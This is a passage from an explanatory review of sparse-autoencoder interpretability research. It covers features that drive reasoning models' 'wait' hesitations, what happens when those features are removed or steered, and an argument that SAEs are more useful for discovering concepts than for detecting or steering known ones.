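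Reasoning models often write "wait" and then reconsider. Hu and colleagues linked this habit to 5,623 of the adapters' 229,000 features. Most of them promote words such as "wait", and the rest are active on the formatting around the user's message. Removing these features from the adapters shortened the answers by more than half. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of difficult competition problems. Changing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

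Removing features that promote "wait" makes the word rarer, as expected. Adding them is a more informative test. When the researchers started without any adapter features and added only one of the two groups, "wait" appeared at most 1.5 times per thousand tokens. It appeared 8.2 times per thousand with both groups, so the groups work together as the adapters' attribution graph had suggested.

All of this happened in the replacement model. To make the same edit in the original reasoning model, Hu and colleagues added copies of the features with their output reversed, which should cancel the originals. At full strength, the model wrote incoherent text. At half strength, its answers became shorter and slightly less accurate. They suspect that the features were receiving inputs unlike those in training. The finding also held in the original model, but someone who had tested the edit only in the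 replacement model would have chosen a strength that made the original's text incoherent.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

After disappointing results on detection and steering, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAEs a lower priority. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that these results cover only half of what SAEs can do. In the tasks where SAEs did badly, researchers already knew the concept and wanted to detect it, promote it or remove it. SAEs have done better when researchers used them to find unknown concepts, such as the features of a headline that predict how many people will click on it.

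Their main reason is that people can check a discovery without the SAE. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, researchers can label the headlines themselves and compare the clicks. That comparison will still be right even if the feature missed half of the protest headlines. Steering uses the feature directly, so any flaw in the feature affects the result.

This is convincing for discoveries about data but less so for discoveries about a model. As Peng and colleagues say, it is easy to check whether a proposed feature is active when a model does addition, but that doesn't show that the original model uses the concept. This is why an intervention was needed to test whether the model used the rabbit concept in the half-written couplet.

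Discovering concepts and acting on them are also less distinct than Peng and colleagues suggest, and they themselves mention increasingly positive results for known concepts. Researchers found both the gender features and the hesitation features without specifying them in advance, then used them to change behavior with some success.

Researchers who discover a concept with a proxy can act on it without using the proxy. Peng and colleagues describe a study in which SAE features revealed that people comparing AI answers had often preferred toxic ones. A developer who trains a model on those comparisons could read them to confirm this, then remove the ones that favor toxic answers. Removing them would change what the model learns even if the SAE were wrong about how any model represents toxicity.
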